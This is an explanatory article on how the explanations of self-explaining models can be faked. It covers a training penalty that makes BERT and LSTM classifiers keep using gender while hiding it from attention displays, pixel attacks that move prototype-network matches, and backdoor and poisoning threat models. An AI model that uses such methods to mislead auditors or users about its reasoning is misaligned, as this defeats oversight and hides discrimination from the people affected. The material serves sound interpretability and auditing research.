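# How the explanations of interpretable-by-design AI models can be faked

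## Models that show their reasons, and what it means to fake them

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that computes an explanation as a step in making its prediction. For example, a self-explaining bird classifier outputs the name of a species along with training photographs whose details resemble the new bird. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" among the other names for the idea. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for an already trained model.

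Since 2019, experiments have shown that an interpretable-by-design model's displayed explanation (the reason the user sees for a prediction) can mislead while the predictions stay accurate. In some experiments, researchers made a small change to the input, and in others they trained the model to mislead. Understanding how this works requires knowing roughly what these models compute and why people expected their explanations to be more trustworthy than post-hoc ones.

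### Why build the explanation in

The best-known argument against explaining black boxes comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She objects to training a black box for something like bail decisions or medical diagnosis and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones.

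Even an approximation that matches a model's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a rule based on race can match the predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin argued that the approximation could not settle whether COMPAS uses race, without claiming to know that it doesn't. In her view, an interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is "faithful to what the model actually computes".

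One worry about interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age and number of past offences. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules, using only age, prior offences and sex, that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS with its 130-odd factors on data from Broward County, Florida. More generally, a finite data set usually permits many different models that fit it about equally well, and among so many, at least one is probably readable. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, were less optimistic. They expected that restricting a model's form would reduce accuracy on complicated data such as images, because it leaves fewer models to choose from.

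The argument is also harder to make for images because nobody can read an image network from top to bottom, as they can a three-rule list. Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained. For images, Rudin proposed a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, and described its explanations as "the actual computations of the model". Most of the later attacks challenge that claim or its equivalent for other kinds of model.

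### From input to output in four kinds of model

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, use one formula for prototype networks and concept models, and it stretches to attention models and extractor-classifier models as well:

prediction = h(g(f(x)))

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The encoder f turns x into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Then g turns the vectors into the part the user sees, and h computes the decision from whatever g passes on.

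A prototype network classifies by resemblance. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model that many later ones follow, and trained it to tell 200 bird species apart. Its f consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network and turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, which are vectors of the same length. For every prototype, g measures the squared distance d² to each patch, converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) with ε a small constant, and keeps the highest score. The score is large when some patch is very close to the prototype and approaches zero as the distance grows. Then h multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against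 the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so each prototype can be shown as a picture. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the resulting explanation in words: the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like that prototypical head, and its wing bars look like those wing bars.

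A concept bottleneck model scores its input on a set of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. An image network encodes the x-ray (f), a layer on top scores ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space (g), and a small network computes the grade from the ten scores (h). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score by hand, and the grade changes accordingly. The knee model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, while the best bird model, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, got the species wrong about 20% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Concept scores are usually graded numbers, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning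 Models* (2021) describes how, even without an attacker, such numbers can carry information about the input that has nothing to do with the named concept. Rounding the scores to yes or no may not prevent this. On simple data, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information than one might expect.

Attention models mostly handle text. In the version that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*, f reads a review and produces one vector per token (roughly, per word). Next, g scores each token and rescales the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. It then averages the vectors using those weights, and h computes the prediction from this average. The user sees the review with the heavily weighted words shaded. Those words did not necessarily produce the verdict, because an encoder that reads the text in order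 blends neighbouring words into each vector. A large weight on "waste" is therefore a weight on a vector that "waste" only partly determines. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with a direct measure of how much each word affects the prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) averaged about 0.37 with an encoder that blends words and about 0.65 with one that treats every word separately. They concluded that standard attention does not explain the model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model.

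In an extractor-classifier model, the explanation is a part of the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one on beer reviews in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. The extractor (f and g together) reads the whole review and selects a few words, the rationale, and the classifier (h) predicts the rating from these words alone. If a beer gets five stars for looks, the rationale should be something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data does not mark which words are right. The training objective adds up the error in the rating, a penalty for each selected word and a penalty for each break in the selection, which favors short, connected phrases. On the appearance rating, about 96% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. The same design works on graphs, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds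 as edges. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graph neural networks (GNNs) in which the extractor gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1 and passes only the subgraph of highest-scoring nodes to the classifier.

The first two designs both have a simple, or at least small, h. In ProtoPNet it is a weighted sum, and in the bird version of the concept model it is a single linear layer. A patient user could check this last step with a calculator, but could not check how the pixels led to the score of 3.954, because f is an ordinary opaque network. Chen and colleagues took theirs from standard designs, one of them with 152 layers, and started from parameters that others had trained for general image recognition. "Looks like" in a ProtoPNet explanation therefore means that two vectors lie close together in a space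 that f has constructed, and a person may not see the likeness. So Rudin was right that the similarities are part of the actual computation, but they come only at the end, after f has processed the image.

Extractor-classifier models have a different weak spot. Their h is also a neural network, but it receives only the selected piece. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the extractor f receives the whole input and the model doesn't show why f picked those words over others.

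### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two properties, since an explanation can have either without the other.

Rudin mentions a network for detecting pneumonia in chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of x-ray machine. Suppose the network had come with a display that outlined a cloudy area of the lung. The outline would be plausible to a radiologist but unfaithful, and probably worse than no explanation, because the radiologist would then have no reason to look for the real cause. Jacovi and Goldberg have a similar worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and assumes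 the explanation is the model's reasoning.

Inspecting the explanation more closely will not expose this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, by deleting the highlighted words and checking that the prediction changes, or by deleting everything else and checking that it stays the same. These tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

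Jacovi and Goldberg saw no reason to exempt self-explaining models from such tests. They wrote that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". They also thought it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples, because every explanation leaves something out and so a counterexample nearly always exists. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Similar caution applies to attacks. A successful attack is strong evidence about what an explanation can guarantee against a person who wants to deceive, but much weaker evidence about how well it serves someone using ordinary inputs and a model that wasn't built to deceive.

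### Two ways to deceive

Faking an explanation means deliberately making it unfaithful while keeping it plausible. One way is to change the explanation but not the prediction. For example, a lender whose model relies on an applicant's sex could have it display income and debts as the reasons instead. The other way is to change the prediction while the explanation still looks innocent. Someone could change a model's reading of a scan from malignant to benign, and the explanation would give the doctor no reason to question the result.

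Both are possible even in a self-explaining model, although h computes the prediction from what is displayed. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, so the best match can move from one to another without changing the prediction. The user also rarely sees everything that h receives. With 200 species there are 2,000 similarity scores, and a readable display has room for only a handful. The rest can change without the user seeing it, and so can the decimals of a concept score.

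Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, add that the right attack depends on who sees the model's output. An expert who disagrees with a wrong prediction can overrule it. They therefore describe a worse case, in which a doctor misreads an image that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker changes the model's prediction to match the doctor's mistake. An explanation that supported the wrong prediction would make it even more convincing.

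### Who could do it, and with what access

An input attack makes a small change to one input and leaves the model unchanged. Attackers usually find the change using gradients. A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For any number that goes into the formula, calculus gives the rate at which the output would rise or fall if that number went up slightly. The gradient is the full list of these rates. Training uses the gradient to repeatedly move each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels in the same way, trimming the total change after each step so that a person doesn't notice it. The target can be the score of a wrong species, the distance to one particular prototype, or the score for "bone spur", because the last two are intermediate results of the same formula. Words can't be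 changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on text have to swap or insert whole words.

All this assumes a white-box attacker, someone who can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. Baniecki and Biecek, like earlier researchers, make this assumption. For an outsider who only submits inputs, such as a clinic that uploads scans to an insurer's system, the assumption holds if the developer has published the parameters or someone has leaked them. Otherwise the outsider has to learn from the system's answers or practise on a similar model, which is slower and less certain. The outsider also has to repeat the work for every new scan.

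A training attack makes a lasting change to the model itself, through its training or its stored parameters. A company that supplies training data could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The company might add a small coloured square to some of the images and label them falsely. But it does not choose the training objective, so it has only indirect influence over the reasons the model displays.

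The developer has no such limits, because building the model gives white-box access to it. A developer can add a term to the training objective that rewards the desired explanation, or tamper with the stored prototypes of a finished model. Baniecki and Biecek used the second method to make a classifier explain bird photographs with pictures of cars. The developer may also be the one who gives the explanations to an auditor, as Azzolin and colleagues assume when they test methods for rejecting unfaithful explanations. A company that may not use gender in its decisions has a motive to train a model that uses it and hides this. One group of researchers trained such a model, whose attention weights concealed its use of gender.

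## Attention weights trained to hide a model's use of gender

Auditors have used attention weights to look for discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied models that guess a person's occupation from a short biography, and took the attention on words such as "she" and "he" as evidence of gender bias. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that a developer who expects this kind of audit can pass it by adding one term to the training objective, so that the model still uses gender but its attention shifts to other words.

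### The extra term

Ordinary training minimises a loss L, the error in the model's predictions. Pruthi and colleagues first draw up a list of words that the model must not appear to use, which they call impermissible. For gender the list contains "he", "she", "Mr.", "Ms." and the like. They then minimise L + R, where

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

For a text of n words, α is the list of the n attention weights, which add up to 1. The mask m is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each impermissible word. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results gives αᵀm, the total attention on impermissible words, so 1 − αᵀm is the attention on all the others. The logarithm is natural. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily R counts relative to prediction error. Pruthi and colleagues tried 0.1 and 1.

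R is zero if the impermissible words get no attention, 0.69λ if they get half of it, and 4.6λ if they get 99%. It grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. R depends only on the attention weights, so it does not penalize the use of gender itself, and L still rewards any accuracy that gender brings. Training pushes the parameters towards values that satisfy both, and nobody has to work out those values in advance.

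Transformers, the networks behind current language models, complicate this slightly because they compute many weighted averages side by side. Each one has its own attention weights and is called a head. BERT, the transformer in these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. One version of the penalty takes the mean over heads:

R = −(λ/|H|) Σₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

Here H is the set of heads, |H| is their number and αₕ is the list of weights in head h. The mean leaves a gap. Suppose there are 12 heads, one puts 90% of its attention on "she" and the other eleven put none there. At λ = 1 that head alone would cost 2.30, but the mean is only 0.19, and an auditor who went through the heads one at a time would find it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried a maximum version:

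R = −λ minₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

The logarithm is lowest for the head with the most attention on impermissible words, so the minimum is that head's value and the penalty is the full 2.30.

### Surgeons and physicians

The main task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues chose this pair because the two groups describe their work in similar words and more than 80% of the surgeons in the data are men. To encourage the models to rely on gender, they also kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can hide a bias, and the size of that bias is not evidence of how biased ordinary hiring software is.

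The researchers trained three kinds of model. The simplest, the embedding model, applies attention directly to a separate vector for each word. The second is an LSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and combines information from neighbouring words before the attention step. The third is BERT, modified to block attention between impermissible words and all other words in every layer, so that information about gender could not pass from "Ms." to "medicine". Only a special token at the start of the text, whose final vector feeds the classifier, could attend to both groups, and the penalty applied to that token's attention.

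With ordinary training, BERT reached 97.2% accuracy, and the head most concentrated on gender words gave them 99.7% of its attention. With the gender words removed from the data, accuracy was 95.0%. Under the maximum version of the penalty with λ = 0.1, every head gave gender words less than 0.001% of its attention, and accuracy was 97.1%. At λ = 1, accuracy was 97.4%.

The table gives results at λ = 0.1 for this task and for one on film reviews. "Attention" is the share of attention on impermissible words, and for BERT it is the share in the worst head.

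| Task and model | Accuracy without the impermissible words | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention | With the penalty: accuracy / attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, embedding model | 93.8% | 96.3% / 51.4% | 96.2% / 4.6% |
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% / 50.3% | 96.4% / 0.08% |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% / 99.7% | 97.1% / under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, embedding model | 48.9% | 70.7% / 48.4% | 67.9% / 36.4% |
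| Film reviews, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% / 77.7% | 60.6% / 0.04% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% / 96.2% | 90.7% / under 0.01% |

The manipulated BERT's accuracy suggests that it still uses gender. It gets 2.1 points more than a BERT that never saw the gender words, or about 106 of the 5,037 test biographies. That evidence is indirect and the gap isn't large, but a second task provides much stronger evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by the pronouns in them. BERT got 72.8% right without pronouns. With pronouns and the penalty it got 99.9%, which it couldn't have done without using the pronouns, yet again no head gave them even 0.001% of its attention.

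The method partly failed on the film-review task. Each input was a review followed by an unrelated sentence from the opening of a Wikipedia page, and the impermissible words were the entire review. The model had to judge the review while attending only to the Wikipedia sentence. BERT did this, but the smaller models could not. The LSTM lost 16 points of accuracy. The embedding model kept most of its accuracy at λ = 0.1 only by leaving 36.4% of its attention on the review, and at λ = 1 its accuracy fell to 48.4%, no better than guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models have too few parameters to classify accurately while keeping their attention off the review. Size can't be the only reason, though, because the same small models handled the pronoun task almost perfectly. Gender is a single fact that a few known words reveal, so a model can probably use it without attending to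 those words much more easily than it can use the tone of a whole review without attending to the review.

### How gender still reaches the prediction

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a model can still use gender words while giving them little attention. The simpler one is that neighbouring positions carry the information. When an LSTM processes "Ms. X practices medicine", its representation of "medicine" also contains information about "Ms.", so attention to "medicine" is partly attention to "Ms." To measure this, the researchers set the manipulated LSTM's attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the pronoun task. The model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. The embedding model, which cannot mix information between words before attention, dropped to about 50% in the same test.

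In the embedding model, training took the other route and lengthened the vectors of the hidden words. A word adds its weight times its vector to the average, so a small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one. For example, a gender word with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of size 1 contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If training cuts the weight to 0.01 and stretches the vector to size 50, the contribution is still 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, but the penalty at λ = 1 falls from −log(0.5) = 0.69 to −log(0.99) = 0.01. The other words now share 0.99 of the attention rather than 0.5, which roughly doubles their part of the average, but training can offset that by shrinking their vectors. On the screen, the gender word goes from heavily shaded to blank, although the model relies on it as much as before.

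Pruthi and colleagues plotted the vector lengths during training. The pronouns' vectors became much longer in the embedding model but not in the LSTM, which didn't need longer vectors.

Neither demonstration covers BERT. The researchers had blocked the mixing route there, and growth alone seems unlikely to be enough, because a vector would have to be 50,000 times as long to match a weight of 0.5 with one of 0.00001. BERT could have rearranged its computation across its many layers and heads, but Pruthi and colleagues did not trace what it did. Their experiments on tasks that turn one sequence into another suggest that many workarounds are possible. In one task, the model had to output a string of tokens in reverse order, so each output token had exactly one correct source. After training with the penalty at λ = 1, the models got 99.8% of tokens right with 0.01% of their attention on the correct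 sources. Some manipulated models attended one or two positions off, where the neighbour's vector presumably held what they needed. Others put all their attention on the first position. Training runs that differed only in their random starting values produced different workarounds, so an auditor who learns to recognise one may not recognise another.

Training with the penalty sometimes makes a model perform worse. In English-to-German translation, the penalty at λ = 0.1 cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 23.7. At λ = 1, the attention fell to 1.1% and the score to 20.6.

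### Three graduate students

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether the shading would fool people by showing it to three graduate students who did not know about the research. The students saw 50 occupation predictions from each of three LSTM models. The text was shaded by ordinary attention for the first model, by the manipulated attention for the second, and for the third by an adversarial attention that Wiegreffe and Pinter had designed to differ as much as possible from the original. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

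For each example, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. They said yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated or adversarial versions. After each set of 50 examples, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. Ordinary attention got 3.00, the manipulated one 2.67 and the adversarial one 1.00.

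The students also saw no sign of gender in the adversarial shading, so the manipulated attention's zero is less impressive than it looks. But the adversarial version mostly put all the weight on one uninformative word, and the students didn't believe it. The manipulated attention removes only the gender words and leaves sensible ones like "medicine" shaded, so the explanation remains plausible. The evidence for that plausibility is one trust rating per scheme from each of three students. The averages of 3.00 and 2.67 come from totals of 9 and 8, so the difference between the honest and the deceptive display is a single step on one student's scale. The students agreed almost perfectly about the individual examples, but three people are too few to establish how often a trained auditor would be deceived.

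The students also had no access to the model. Someone who can submit inputs could change "Ms." to "Mr." and "she" to "he" and see whether the prediction changes. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) proved that if two inputs differ in only one feature and receive different decisions, a post-hoc explanation that omits this feature is detectably false. The reasoning doesn't depend on where the explanation came from, so it should apply to attention as well. But it requires finding such a pair, and a biography with many other clues may get the same label under either gender even though the model gives gender some weight.

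### The dispute over attention as explanation

Pruthi and colleagues joined an existing argument about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace had already found that attention correlates weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They also took a trained model and shuffled its attention weights among the words, holding everything else fixed. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but both gave an output of 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued that if such different weights give the same output, nobody should tell a user that the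 model reached its decision because of "waste". They did find exceptions, such as hospital records showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the verdict is a single number, so one would expect many different weightings to give the same verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first false.

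They ran experiments to support this. In one, they gave every word equal weight. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as perfect) for sorting news stories by topic fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model barely needed attention for that task and shuffling its weights could prove nothing. In another, they gave a trained LSTM's weights to a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights evidently held some information about which words matter that was useful to another model.

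Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a single adversarial model to match the original's predictions on every text while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had set by hand. On film reviews, one such adversary was as accurate as the original with clearly different attention. But the simple model scored only 0.700 when guided by adversarial weights, compared with 0.905 when guided by the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can serve as a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be wary.

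The objection about hand-set weights doesn't apply to the gender experiment, because one trained model computes the misleading weights for every input. The result also looks believable because the training targets chosen words, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversary to make its weights as different as possible from the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with a simple model might well miss this manipulation. The manipulated weights still favour words like "medicine", so a simple model guided by them could do nearly as well as before. The embedding model reached 93.8% without any gender words and 96.3% with them.

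Pruthi and colleagues left open whether attention is meaningful in a model trained in the ordinary way, but pointed out that any insight from the weights would depend on knowing the training objective. This point is compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's view of such models. A researcher who trained a model may learn something from its attention, but a regulator who receives the model from a company doesn't know what the company trained it for, and so can't rule out a term like R in the training objective.

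Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that researchers who want to measure faithfully how much each input word matters should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose, instead of attention. These methods estimate a word's effect on the output, for example from gradients. The advice is reasonable, but saliency methods give post-hoc explanations, so following it gives up the advantage that a built-in explanation was supposed to have.

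### Attention in current transformers

The 2019 dispute was mostly about small networks with one attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately produced a gap between a word's weight and its contribution. Recent measurements suggest that this gap also exists in large transformers, which have many layers, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put a number on a token's contribution within an attention layer. If α is the token's attention weight, v its vector after the layer's transformations and o the sum that the layer outputs, then

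contribution = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

The double bars stand for length, and the cosine is 1 if v points the same way as o, 0 if it is at right angles to it and −1 if it points the opposite way. The three factors are the weight, the relative size of the vector and its direction, and the contributions of all tokens add up to 1. To test the formula, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by four different measures, deleted the top-ranked ones and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. Raw attention was the least accurate measure of which tokens mattered. Including vector size improved it, and including direction improved it further. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contribution, or 45% with the first token left out. Those percentages assume that the formula defines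 contribution correctly, so the deletion test is better evidence.

The first token matters so much because it is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of what the text is about. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the vector at that position is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head. The first token therefore combines a large weight with a short vector, the reverse of the worked example.

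Sinks also appear in models that answer questions about pictures. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that in four such models, a few patches of the picture held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's output. When the researchers adjusted those patches so that they no longer attracted attention, accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the adjustment, the most-attended patch was never on the object in question, so someone reading the attention map would have been wrong every time about where the answer came from. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of the pictures, depending on the model. This correction does not suit every model, because Gemma-4 models use their sinks, and removing them changed the output.

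Deliberately raising attention can also have little effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small language models. Predictions did not improve overall, even though the researchers had found signs that these words help the models keep track of context. The evidence is thin for some of the models, which had only two runs each, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances.

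Attention weights can still be useful. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention over all heads works for some language models but fails badly for others, because only some heads track the words that matter. To learn which heads to rely on, they removed random parts of the input, recorded how much less likely the model's answer became, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict those changes. A word's score is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient. These scores were about as good as those from methods that repeat the removals for every new text, and took far less computation. This is probably the best current case for attention as an explanation, and it works because the researchers first checked the attention weights against the measured effects of removing input.

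None of these studies tested the newer methods on a model trained to hide its use of gender, but the formulas give some idea of whether they would expose one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure multiplies weight by vector size, so it should detect a model that hides gender by growing vectors, since 0.01 × 50 counts the same as 0.5 × 1. It would miss gender information that had already moved into the vector for "medicine". Cohen-Wang and colleagues' score is a sum of attention weights, each multiplied by a coefficient, so a word with almost no weight in any head gets a score near zero unless some coefficient is enormous. The removal tests would still expose the model, because deleting "Ms." would change the output more than the score predicted.

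A different response is to design the model so that a sensitive feature such as sex can influence the output only through the attention matrix. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) describes a transformer built this way. Its training penalises differences between the attention weights for the real input and for versions of it with the sensitive feature changed. The guarantee covers only the first attention layer. From the second layer on, every position already contains a mixture of all the features, so a weight on one position no longer refers to a single feature.

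## Image changes that make a prototype network match the wrong part

An attacker can make an honestly trained prototype network give a misleading explanation by changing the pixels of a single image. For example, the network still names the right species of bird but matches a stored picture of a head to the bird's stomach. By contrast, a developer had to train a model to hide gender from an attention display.

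### A 2 that resembles a 0

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked two models that classify handwritten digits. Both fit a form that other researchers had proposed in 2018 to make explanations stable:

prediction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is the score for one feature that the user can look at, and each w is that feature's weight. The designers limited how fast the weights can change as the scores change, but not how fast the scores can change as the pixels change. Zheng and colleagues exploited this omission.

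One of the models, SENN (short for self-explaining neural network), had 12 feature scores. The attack takes a 9 and a 2 and searches for an altered 9, written x*, that minimises

‖c(x*) − c(2)‖ + λL(x*)

The first term is the distance between the altered 9's feature scores and the 2's. L is the prediction error if the right answer is 9, so the second term discourages changes that would alter the label. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is a lot if pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The altered digits still looked much like the originals.

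The altered 9 got feature scores close to those of the 2, and SENN still labelled it a 9. Zheng and colleagues then ran the attack on the whole test set, counting only alterations that preserved the label. The distance between an altered digit's scores and those of a digit from another class was typically smaller than the distance between an ordinary digit's scores and those of the nearest example of its own class.

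The other model, PrototypeDL, is a predecessor of ProtoPNet that compares whole images instead of patches. It had 15 prototypes, and its feature scores are the distances from the input to each of them. The weights are constants, so PrototypeDL gets a perfect result on the designers' measure of stability, however wildly the distances behave. Here the attack maximises

D − λR − ξL − α‖c‖

where D is the average distance to prototypes of the correct digit and R the average distance to all the others. L again protects the label, and the last term keeps the distances from becoming suspiciously large. Zheng and colleagues give the distances for five digits:

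| Input | Nearest prototype of the correct digit, before | The same, after | Nearest prototype of any digit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | a 0, at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a 0, at 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | a 7, at 0.95 |

The model labels the first image a 2 even though the closest prototype is a 0. This can happen because the last layer uses all 15 distances, and many combinations of distances produce the label 2. Zheng and colleagues required the label to stay the same, but they enforced this only through the penalty L and don't report how often the label changed on PrototypeDL.

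The result is a poor deception because anyone can see that a 2 is not a 0. The altered 2 was also between 0.94 and 1.63 from every prototype, whereas the original distances ranged from 0.23 to 2.34, so a user who saw the numbers would notice that no prototype matched well. Zheng and colleagues were more worried about tasks like cancer detection, where the user doesn't know in advance what the right explanation looks like.

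### Moving a match from head to stomach

ProtoPNet's explanations look more convincing because they are real photographs with boxes drawn on them. The similarity score behind them, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), rises steeply for very close matches. Ignoring the tiny ε, the score is 0.69 when the squared distance d² is 1, 2.4 when it is 0.1 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. ProtoPNet stretches each prototype's 49 patch scores over the photograph as a heat map and draws a box around the hottest area.

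Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that such a display makes sense to people only if two patches look similar to ProtoPNet exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed one experiment against each direction of that claim. (They write the score with d in place of d², but it still rises as the distance shrinks.)

To show that patches can be similar for the network and not for a person, they took a correctly classified bird and one of its best-matching prototypes, for example a head that the network had found on the bird's head. They then chose other patches, such as those on the stomach, and searched for a change to the pixels that maximises

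(average score on the stomach patches) − (average score on the head patches)

No pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and the search took 40 steps of at most 2 levels each. The changes, which a person would not notice, affected only the parts of the photograph relevant to the two sets of patches. Afterwards the network matched the head prototype to the stomach, in some cases with a higher score than it had originally given the head. The altered images reached scores of 4 or more, which are very high for these networks.

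The networks still classified every altered image correctly, even though the objective has no term to protect the label. This is probably because the last layer receives only each prototype's highest score, not where in the image it occurred. A head prototype that scores 5 on a stomach therefore supports the species as much as one that scores 5 on a head.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often this attack works. On 200 correctly classified test images, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary other patch. They counted an image as a success if at least one of the five then scored higher at the new patch than at the old one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with the larger ResNet-34. This definition of success is generous, because only one prototype has to move and the new patch need not be an absurd one.

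### Compression as a hidden clue

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment needs no gradients, and the problem it demonstrates could arise by accident. JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding detail, which leaves faint artefacts. The researchers picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed their training images to 20% quality and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Something similar could happen in a hospital if most of the images of one disease came from a clinic with different equipment.

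They then took compressed test images from those species that the network had classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and gave the network the uncompressed version of the same photograph. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but in their examples the prototype's score dropped sharply. The scores shrank by different proportions, and different prototypes became the best matches.

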